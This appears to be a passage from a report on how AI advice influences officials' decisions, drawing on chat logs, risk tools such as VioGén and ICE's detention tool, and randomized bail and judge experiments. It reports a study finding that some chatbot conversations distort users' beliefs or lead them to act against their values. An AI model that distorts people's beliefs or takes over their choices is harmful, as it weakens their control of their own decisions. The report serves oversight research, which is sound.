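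OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) quotes a prompt requesting policy questions for the city to consider. This gives the model more influence than a request to polish a letter, because the model is proposing the agenda. The chat doesn't show whether the city took up any of the suggestions. But cities publish many of their final documents, so a records requester could compare those with the chats to see how much staff changed.

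The cities redacted some chat content, including details of an active police investigation. Several logs end with the user asking how to export a ChatGPT history, which suggests that staff collected their own records and could have deleted embarrassing chats first.

*GovChat* gathers 3,216 released chat threads from 15 state and local governments in five states, dating from 2023 to 2026, and describes the collection as the first of its kind. It also catalogues chatbots at 53 federal agencies but includes no federal logs.

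The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology released the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then its minister. johansen.se's *Why a journalist could obtain a minister's ChatGPT prompts* argues that such chats may be official records if an official uses a government device to explore policy. But the department refused a request for its staff's chats in April 2025, according to its *Records of interactions with ChatGPT* (2025), and another for ministers' chats in May. In Pennsylvania, a reporter's organisation asked more than two dozen state agencies for ChatGPT logs. The governor's office called them exempt notes and working papers, and many will probably stay secret after a February 2026 ruling by the state's open records agency, according to WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials' AI conversations may be limited* (2026).

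### Classifying 1.5 million conversations

A company that runs a chatbot can study far more conversations than anyone who has to request them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It looked for conversations that could leave users less in control of their own beliefs and choices.

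They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone values, so the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment, in three forms:

- reality distortion potential, where the conversation could give the user false beliefs;
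- value judgment distortion potential, where the user leaves moral judgments to the AI;
- action distortion potential, where the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on her values.

A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each form of disempowerment potential as absent, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it in daily life, and vulnerability, such as a personal crisis. All four were associated with higher rates of disempowerment potential.

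Reality distortion potential was the most common severe form, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two were rarer, but each still occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. When moderate cases are included, at least one of the three forms occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about society and culture. The rate was below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use.

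Some users showed signs of actual harm. Users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These are minimum figures because people who later regret something seldom return to tell the chatbot.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics doesn't fully explain the increase. New models, different users or a greater willingness to confide in a chatbot could each have contributed, but the data aren't enough to separate their effects.

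Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential higher than average, even when they had already adopted false beliefs. Officials' satisfaction with a chatbot is therefore a poor guide to whether it informs them well.

More than 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this test is weaker than it might seem. On a four-level scale, a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would also fall within one level on all but the severe ones. The screening step also dropped slightly more than a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise. They studied only one company's product and examined each conversation in isolation, so they could not follow a user who came back every day.

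### Running the same method on government accounts

Nobody appears to have published a similar study of government accounts, but Sharma and colleagues have released their prompts, so an agency could adapt them. The definitions would need the most work. A judge who rules against her own preferences because the law requires it is doing her job, so her personal values are the wrong standard. The agency would have to check whether officials did the reasoning that their office requires. The table shows how the levels of action distortion potential might translate.

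| Level | In the study | For a judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | The user keeps full control | She supplies the result and the reasons, and the model writes them up |
| Mild | The user asks for input but decides | She asks for the best arguments on each side |
| Moderate | The user hands over some significant decisions | She asks how to rule on a motion and adopts the answer |
| Severe | The user hands over many decisions | She does this in case after case |

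The screening step would need to change too, because a request to summarise exhibits could look purely technical even though an omission from the summary might change the ruling. People who know the work would have to label a set of real conversations by hand to test the classifier. The agency would also have to keep its logs long enough, and connect each conversation to the same official's other conversations and to the final decision. To protect confidential cases, it could analyse the logs on its own network and publish only totals, but an outsider such as an inspector general should choose the sample.

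That sample has to be large. If 0.076% of conversations were severe cases, *GovChat*'s 3,216 threads would contain about two. Estimating a rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 randomly chosen conversations. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil, at least, has more than enough traffic for that.

### Spain's domestic violence scores

Unlike most chatbot conversations, older risk-scoring tools produce a clear recommendation that an official either accepts or rejects. Several governments have records of what officials did with these recommendations.

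Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007. They ask a victim of domestic violence a series of questions, and the software turns her answers into a score for the risk of further abuse. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* explains that the score determines her protection. At the lowest levels officers occasionally check on her discreetly, and at the highest they may guard her house. Prosecutors and judges also see the score.

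Police officers can overrule VioGén's risk score but accept it about 95% of the time, Spanish officials told the New York Times, whose investigation appeared in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, by the algorithm-auditing foundation Eticas, gives the same figure. Juan José López-Ossorio, a psychologist who helped develop VioGén, told ABC News that officers with long experience of the tool tend to trust it and that it reduces bias in their judgments.

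That may be true, but at least 247 women were killed by a current or former partner after VioGén had assessed them. A judicial review of 98 of these killings found that the software had scored 55 of the victims as negligible or low risk. This doesn't give an error rate, because the review covered only women who died. But a higher score might have brought more protection in those 55 cases, and the Interior Ministry could publish how many of the scores an officer had raised. It could do the same for the 14% of women at "low" risk who later reported further harm. If officers raised those women's scores no more often than anyone else's, the officers' reviews added little.

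Eticas (2024) worked from outside the ministry because the ministry never accepted its offer of a free, confidential internal audit. In January 2025 the government announced a major overhaul of VioGén, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The 95% figure describes the older version, and the ministry does not appear to have published a comparable figure for the new one.

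### A detention tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has a tool that advises officers whether to detain or release immigrants. Vice's *ICE modified its risk assessment software so it automatically recommends detention* reports that officers overrode nearly 22% of the tool's recommendations in its first year. After ICE changed the algorithm in 2014, the override rate fell to 7.6%. This may be because the new version recommended what officers would have done anyway, not because they became more deferential.

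On 5 June 2017 ICE changed the tool again, so that it could recommend detention or refer a case to a supervisor but not recommend release. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions just before and after that date. Releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. The tool now recommended detention in more than nine cases in ten, yet officers overrode that advice only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release.

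Before the change, officers overrode advice to release well over half the time but almost never overrode advice to detain. A single override rate would have hidden this difference. Staff could still override the tool, as an ICE spokesman pointed out in 2018 (quoted in Justia's *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*), but few did.

In 2017, ICE stopped its tool from recommending release, which Hausman describes as a policy decision carried out through software. So officers lost effective authority to the ICE managers who chose what the tool could recommend. The tool's risk scores changed at the same time, and Hausman cannot separate the effect of that change from the effect of removing the release option.

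Overrides were still rare a few years later. Across fiscal years 2022 and 2023, ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people the tool recommended detaining, or about 3%, according to HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*, an article on a June 2024 report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. The inspector general sampled 266 of those releases and found that staff had not adequately justified 71% of them. HSToday describes no similar check on the other 327,724 cases, in which officers followed the recommendation. The records are also incomplete, because ICE skipped the assessment for a third of the people it detained in 2023.

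ICE agreed to a recommendation that it write a formal policy on documenting decisions, especially those that depart from the tool's advice. The official tracking page for *ICE’s risk classification assessment process was not consistently used* marks that recommendation as closed. A companion page shows that the recommendation to put an ICE office in charge of the tool is still open.

### Reasons to reject but not to accept

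The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool, or IPIC, suggests which immigration case an official should deal with next and what action to consider. Privacy International, a campaign group, analysed documents that the department had disclosed and reported in October 2024 that officials had to explain rejecting a suggestion but not accepting one. They also had more time to change a rejection than an acceptance.

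Requiring officials to give a reason only when they reject the AI's advice favours acceptance. It also makes the log poor evidence of how they decided, because an acceptance without reasons looks the same whether the official studied the case or clicked without reading it. Niu proposes requiring a reason for approvals too, which would make the log more informative.

The Home Office's reply appears in ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the UK's information regulator. The department said it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. It said a person reviews every recommendation where a decision would affect a migrant, and that accepting a recommendation does not by itself carry out the action. It also described IPIC as a set of business rules, not a trained model. The regulator accepted this account and let the department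 withhold the remaining details.

All of this describes what staff should do. The rate at which they reject IPIC's recommendations would show whether they do it, but the department does not appear to have published one. Computer Weekly reported that in August 2025 Privacy International filed a complaint with the regulator about IPIC and a second tool. No outcome appears to be public. According to Privacy International, lawyers for people in immigration detention said that officials sometimes accepted IPIC's recommendations without giving any reasons.

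### Kentucky's bail judges

Judges in Kentucky often rejected the recommendations, but the recommendations still changed their decisions. Officials there score defendants as low, moderate or high risk by adding up points for factors such as missed court dates. From 8 June 2011, a state law required judges to consider the risk level, and it recommended releasing everyone at low or moderate risk without a cash payment. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason over the phone, even one as brief as "flight risk".

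*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2025) examined about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law, judges required no cash payment in 32% of cases, though 90% of defendants scored low or moderate. After the law, decisions to require no cash payment rose by 50% for those defendants. These figures imply that judges still rejected the recommendation about half the time.

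Some of the increase could have come from judges who ignored the risk levels until the law required them to consider them. Albright estimated that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the cases in which they weren't, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cutoff between moderate and high risk. Since most judges learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation, Albright suggests it worked by protecting them from blame if a released person committed a crime.

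The Intercept (2020) reported that more than half of the initial change had disappeared by the start of 2016, and that nobody oversaw how judges used the scores. It also described a 2019 study which found that judges were more likely to override a moderate score and require cash from Black defendants than from white ones, a difference that a statewide override rate would not have shown.

### Twenty seconds per target

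The best-known figure for review time comes from interviews, not from a log. In April 2024 +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* reported that an Israeli military AI system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants for possible air strikes. One source said officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The article relied on six unnamed intelligence officers, whose accounts the Guardian also received before publication, according to The Washington Times (2024).

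A person can read about 80 words in 20 seconds. Nover reports in *Israel's lethal AI* that Lavender has a known error rate of 10%, but the reported check only confirmed that a target was male, so it could not detect a civilian man whom the system had mistaken for a militant.

The Israeli military disputed the report. It said that analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* adds that the military described its software as a tool for managing intelligence. Both accounts could be partly right, because tired officers with quotas to meet may skip a proper examination even when the rules require it. Time stamps in the military's systems could probably show how long reviews took, but the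 military does not appear to have published them. Without them, the 20-second figure remains one officer's estimate for the first weeks of the war, not an average.

### When overrides fall from 12% to 5%

Suppose two agencies each decide 1,000 cases a year with advice from an AI system that is wrong in 100 of them. At both agencies, officials override 12% of the recommendations in the first year and 5% in the second. Each case has two possible outcomes, so overriding wrong advice produces the right one.

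| | Agency A, year 1 | Agency A, year 2 | Agency B, year 1 | Agency B, year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overrides | 120 | 50 | 120 | 50 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 80 | 20 | 40 | 45 |
| Correct advice rejected | 40 | 30 | 80 | 5 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 20 | 80 | 60 | 55 |
| Wrong final decisions | 60 | 110 | 140 | 60 |

Officials at Agency A and Agency B override the AI at the same rate. But wrong decisions have almost doubled at Agency A, where officials have largely stopped catching the AI's mistakes, and have fallen by more than half at Agency B, where officials have learned when to trust its advice.

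In the second year, each agency had 100 wrong recommendations and only 50 overrides, so at least 50 wrong recommendations must have gone through in each. Whenever the override rate is below the AI's error rate, the share of wrong decisions is at least the difference between the two.

Experienced reviewers could tell the two agencies apart by deciding each agency's 50 overridden cases again without seeing the AI's or the official's conclusion. They would side with the official in 20 cases at Agency A and 45 at Agency B. To measure the AI's true error rate, the agencies also need the same kind of review for a random sample of all cases, including those where officials accepted the advice. Counting only the errors that officials caught would understate that rate. At Agency A, it would appear to fall from 8% to 2%, and managers might conclude that the software had improved.

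Calculating override rates separately for easy and hard cases helps avoid mistaking a change in the mix of cases for a change in how officials work. If officials override 4% of recommendations in easy cases and 20% in hard ones, the overall rate is 12% when there are equal numbers of each. If easy cases grow to about 94% of the total, the overall rate drops to 5% although nobody has changed how they work.

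A sudden drop on the day of a software update suggests that the tool caused it, as with ICE's changes, while a slow decline is more consistent with growing trust or fatigue. Comparing quiet and busy days can help to distinguish trust from fatigue. Suppose Agency A's officials caught 17 of 50 errors on quiet days in the second year and 3 of 50 on busy days. They could evidently still recognise many mistakes when they had time to look, so hiring staff might do more good than replacing the software. The comparison is fair only if cases aren't also harder on busy days.

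Even with all these splits, an override rate does not measure counterfactual influence.

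## Experiments on how far AI advice changes decisions

Researchers can measure how far AI advice changes officials' decisions by randomly choosing which cases come with advice. The cases with and without it should otherwise be alike on average, so any difference in decisions larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the advice. Logs alone can't show this effect, because an official whose decision matches the advice might have made the same decision without it.

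Researchers can use random assignment in three ways:

- They can show the advice in some cases and withhold it in others. This is possible in real cases, but it measures the effect of having the advice, not of reversing it.
- They can vary the advice, so that some officials see a recommendation to grant an application and others see a recommendation to refuse the same one. This measures counterfactual influence directly, but usually requires mock or past cases.
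- They can plant known errors in the advice and count how many the officials catch. Other officials must get correct advice on the same cases, because someone who rejects everything would also "catch" every error.

### Bail decisions in Dane County and Utah

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature bond (a signed promise to return to court) or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and a second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe what they believe was the first randomised trial of such a score with real judges. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, clerks calculated the PSA for every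 case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even.

The interim analysis covered 1,891 cases. The judge gave signature bonds in 705 of the 943 cases without the PSA and in 705 of the 948 with it, so the PSA had little effect on the overall rate, but decisions did change in both directions. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that the judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it.

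*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial of the PSA, with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Judges there make the first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing. The table shows how often judges in the two trials required cash bail, calculated from the published counts and percentages.

| Recommendation | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
| --- | --- | --- |
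| Dane County: cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Dane County: signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Utah: stricter than simple release | 85% | 84% |
| Utah: release without payment | 80% | 72% |

A log of the Dane County cases in which the judge saw the PSA would show cash bail about 40 percentage points more often when the PSA recommended it than when it didn't. But the gap was 28 points even in cases where the judge never saw the recommendation, presumably because judges also worry about long criminal records. Seeing the recommendation can therefore account for only the other 12 points. If the advice moves judges equally whether or not it recommends cash bail, 12 points is a rough estimate of its counterfactual influence, with a margin of error of about eight points. The same calculation for Utah gives about seven points.

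In Utah nearly all of the change came from recommendations to release, as with the lenient recommendations in Kentucky. Judges were far harsher than the PSA's recommendations, and still required cash bail in 72% of the cases where they saw a PSA recommendation to release.

The final Dane County results also show modest shifts towards the recommendations (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*). Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 58% received signature bonds when the court did not see the PSA and 45% when it did. The lawyers on both sides saw the PSA whenever the court did, so some of this effect may have come through their arguments.

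*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that the interim analysis considers only one judge, and simulates several judges to examine how the estimated effect could be biased. One possible source of bias is that a judge who sees the PSA in half of her cases may learn which facts it weighs and consider the same facts in the other half, which would make the PSA's measured effect too small.

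### Whether the judge should have listened

The Dane County decisions would probably not have been better if the PSA had influenced the judge more. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared decisions by the judge alone, the judge with the PSA, and the PSA alone. They counted it as a mistake to release someone on a signature bond who then missed court or committed a crime, or to require cash bail from someone who would have done neither if released.

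Nobody can observe the second kind of mistake directly, because a person who had to post cash bail was never released on a signature bond. But random assignment lets researchers compare the judge's mistakes with and without the PSA. Both groups of cases should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If the judge gives signature bonds to fewer of those people in one group, she must have required cash bail from more of them.

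The PSA made no significant difference to the judge's rate of mistakes. The PSA never decided a case by itself, so the researchers could only calculate upper and lower limits when comparing the judge with the PSA alone. Even so, following the PSA every time would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail, especially for non-white people. Llama 3, an open language model, was also harsher than the judge when given the facts that the PSA uses. It is now an old model and was given only a dozen facts about each person, so this is weak evidence about what a current model would do with the full file.

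The PSA did not change outcomes in the trial either. Griffin and colleagues report new criminal activity in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without, and no significant change in missed court dates or days in jail. They suggest that the PSA was poor at telling risky people from safe ones, and that bail itself deterred only about 5% of people. If they are right, even perfect advice could hardly have reduced crime, so the similar outcomes don't show that the advice left decisions unchanged.

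Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, also concludes from a review of the research that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* notes that judges often ignore such recommendations, which most jurisdictions treat as advisory. Spanish police accept VioGén's risk scores about 95% of the time, but without a trial that withholds some scores, nobody knows how many of those decisions the software changed.

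Newer systems may have more influence than the ones tested in these experiments. The PSA gives a judge a few numbers that she can easily compare with her own view of the file, while a language model can write the summary from which she forms that view.

### Automation bias before language models

Automation bias is strongest when people defer to a machine despite contradictory evidence. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for it in three survey experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants made a hypothetical personnel decision after receiving advice that conflicted with other information. Some were told the advice came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. The first two experiments used 605 and 904 members of the public, and the third used 1,345 civil servants.

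Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert, but the civil servants did not. They took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them unusually alert to discrimination. The finding that people trust software no more than experts is only partly reassuring, because officials can also defer too much to experts.

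In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a national security task, identifying aircraft. Participants gave an answer, saw a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. If this holds for officials, a short introductory course could make them more deferential to AI than no course would. But the participants were members of the public with no career at stake and no training in identifying aircraft.

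Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest because they used short, simple advice. They provide little evidence about the decisions of an analyst who works all day with a chatbot that drafts text, answers objections and retains information from the file.

The clearest test using planted errors comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience helped, but even these specialists, who were looking at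 the scans themselves, misclassified more than half of those with wrong suggestions.

### Pakistan's judges and JudgeGPT

The largest experiment with judges and a language model took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models that searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes before it answers. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges, about half of the country's total, to three groups. The first, with 1,197 judges, received the tool and training in how to use it. The second, with 180, received the tool and a general course on technology and law. The third, with 182, received only the general course.

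Judges with the tool and specific training sent about 212 more prompts each than judges with no access, while those with the tool and the general course sent only about 25 more. Agency staff may therefore make little use of a chatbot if no one shows them how to use it.

Districts where more judges had both the tool and specific training resolved more cases. In a district where about a fifth of judges had both, Mehmood and colleagues estimate an increase of 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals per resolved case did not rise. An increase this large is hard to believe. If all judges normally resolve about the same number of cases, each judge in that fifth would have had to resolve almost a third more to raise the district's total by 6.3%. They were sending about five prompts a week, while an average judge in the study decides 115 cases a month. The estimate also comes from comparing districts,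 where other things may have changed, so the direct evidence on adoption is stronger.

The chat logs give more direct evidence of how much authority judges gave the tool. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already reached a conclusion and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, the judge asked the tool to assess the right decision, produce the reasoning or write an opinion with little input. Training appeared to shift judges towards using the tool after they had made a decision, for example to improve a text.

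The share of prompts can't be read as a share of decisions, because a judge may send many prompts about one case or ignore the answer. The experiment randomly varied who had JudgeGPT, not what it advised, and mainly measured speed, appeals and the quality of writing, so it can't show how often a judge would have ruled the other way if JudgeGPT had recommended doing so. No published experiment appears to have tested this with working judges and a current language model, or with intelligence analysts or the staff who write US regulations.

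### When a model decides the judges' case

Another kind of experiment replaces the human official with an AI. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had given to 31 US federal judges and later to 91 law students. The case comes from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A military chief had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the legal issue was whether he could be guilty of aiding those crimes without specifically directing his help towards them.

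The experiment varied the precedent and the defendant's character. Half of the participants received a precedent that supported upholding the conviction, and the other half received one that supported reversing it. The defendant was either a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who mocked the tribunal, a difference that was supposed to be legally irrelevant. GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times.

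The table gives the approximate share of convictions that each group upheld, worked out from the published differences between the groups.

| | Precedent for upholding | Precedent for reversing | Sympathetic defendant | Unsympathetic defendant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 76% | 90% | 84% |
| Students | 92% | 60% | 77% | 77% |
| Judges | 65% | 86% | 56% | 93% |

GPT-4o and the students responded to precedent but not to sympathy, while the judges did the opposite. Posner and Saran are too generous in concluding that GPT-4o applies precedent correctly, since it upheld about three quarters of convictions even when the precedent favored reversal. The judges' odd result on precedent may be partly noise, because only 31 judges took part and the difference was not statistically significant.

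None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, although it apparently affected their rulings. Anyone who looks for AI influence by reading judgments may therefore miss it, because judges may not report, or even know, what influenced them.

In 12 of 14 new runs with other models, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges', but some models responded to sympathy, one of them in the reverse direction. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the sympathetic details because it received summaries of the longest documents, but by their own description those details were in the briefs and the statement of facts, which it received in full. Gemini 3 Pro's decisions differed from the students' by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 11 for GPT-4o, so "decides like a student" is a poor description of newer models.

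Which behaviour is better depends partly on what a judge's role should be. Formalists think judges should apply the law however they feel about the result, so by their standard GPT-4o did better than the professional judges. Legal realists hold that judges do, and sometimes should, depart from rules that would produce bad outcomes. Posner and Saran reject the idea that GPT-4o was the better judge, because it would imply that law students are better judges than professionals.

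That argument is weak, and one case can't settle the dispute. Students could be better at ignoring an irrelevant fact in one exercise and still be worse at running a trial, questioning a witness or recognising an absurd result. The realist case for discretion is also less convincing here, since a defendant's later work for reconciliation has little to do with whether he aided war crimes. But his remorse might be evidence of what he had intended. The precedents were also persuasive rather than binding, so a judge could lawfully disagree with them.

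These experiments show what a model would decide if someone put it in charge, but they don't measure whether courts defer to one. Judges could ignore a model that decides every case perfectly, or defer to one that decides badly.

### From the laboratory to a real caseload

Results from students may not carry over to judges. In the war crimes experiment, the two groups responded to the same file in nearly opposite ways. Spamann and Klöhn argue that researchers should not use students as substitutes for judges, and the same caution applies to using members of the public in place of intelligence analysts.

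The frequency of errors matters too. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the suggestions in the main test were wrong. A good AI system may make a serious mistake in only 1% of memos, and someone who has read 99 sound ones has less reason to look closely at the next. Laboratory participants also know researchers are studying them and usually have a fixed amount of time, so they may be more careful than officials with a backlog. But a judge has much more reason to be careful than a volunteer, because a judge's mistake could put someone in jail.

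Field trials avoid many of these problems, but their results still depend on where they ran. Showing judges the PSA made them stricter with some people in Dane County and, on balance, more lenient in Utah. The same office may also respond differently after the vendor replaces the model. A low estimate of the PSA's influence in these trials is therefore a poor reason to skip testing a drafting tool.

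### A test that an agency could run

The most useful test would plant errors in closed cases, so that no real person's rights depend on the result. Suppose an agency decides applications for exemptions from a rule. It could proceed as follows:

1. An outside body picks a random sample of closed cases and removes names and other details that staff might recognise.
2. Experienced reviewers agree on the right outcome without seeing any AI output. They drop cases on which reasonable officials could differ.
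3. The agency's AI system writes a memo for each case. For some copies, the reviewers plant one serious error, such as a missing precedent or a wrong date that changes the recommended outcome.
4. Each official decides a set of cases under normal time pressure. Chance determines whether a case comes with no memo, a correct memo or a faulty one, and nobody sees the same case twice.
5. The official records a decision and the reasons for it, and afterwards learns which memos were faulty.

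Staff should agree in advance to occasional tests without knowing when errors will appear. The agency should publish only group results and promise not to use them for discipline. Otherwise staff will treat the tests as exams and check far more than usual.

Suppose 60 officials decide 20 cases each, split evenly between cases with no memo, a correct memo and a faulty memo, so that each group has 400 decisions. Officials reach the right outcome in 80% of cases without a memo, 90% with a correct one and 50% with a faulty one. The counterfactual influence of the advice is the 40-point drop in right outcomes when a faulty memo replaces a correct one. The margin of error would be at least six points, and more if officials differ widely from one another.

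The agency can also work out whether the memos help. If a share p of them contain such an error, the share of right decisions with a memo is:

(1 − p) × 90% + p × 50%

As long as p is below 25%, this is higher than the 80% that officials achieve alone. Officials can therefore make better decisions even when the advice influences them substantially. But in the test, half of the faulty memos lead to a wrong decision, so the agency can't describe its officials' review as a reliable safeguard.

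This test still uses far more errors than staff would meet in practice. To get 400 faulty memos at a realistic error rate of 1%, the agency would need 40,000 decisions. Airports deal with a similar problem by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage during ordinary shifts. An agency that works from electronic files could occasionally add a closed case to the normal queue and block the new decision from taking effect. Courts would find this harder because real cases have parties and hearings, but judges could do the exercise during training, with their own clerks.

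The planted error should match the participants' job. For rule writers, the reviewers could remove one serious objection from the summary of public comments on a past rulemaking, then see whether anybody finds it in the comments themselves. For intelligence analysts, they could change a model's "roughly even chance" to "likely" without changing the evidence. Analysts may remember the outcomes of old intelligence questions, so obscure ones are better.

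With language models, an agency can also vary the advice in live cases without inventing any. Suttle describes research by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which the same models, given the same facts and law, often reached different conclusions. An agency could run its model twice on each case. When the two recommendations conflict, it would randomly choose which one to show the official first, then show the other before the decision became final. The official's provisional decision, made after seeing only the first recommendation, would be used to measure the advice's influence. The person affected would be better protected than if the agency ran the model only once, because the official would know about the disagreement before making a final decision. The estimate would cover only cases where the model is inconsistent. These are probably the closest cases, and officials may rely on advice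 more heavily in them than in easy ones.
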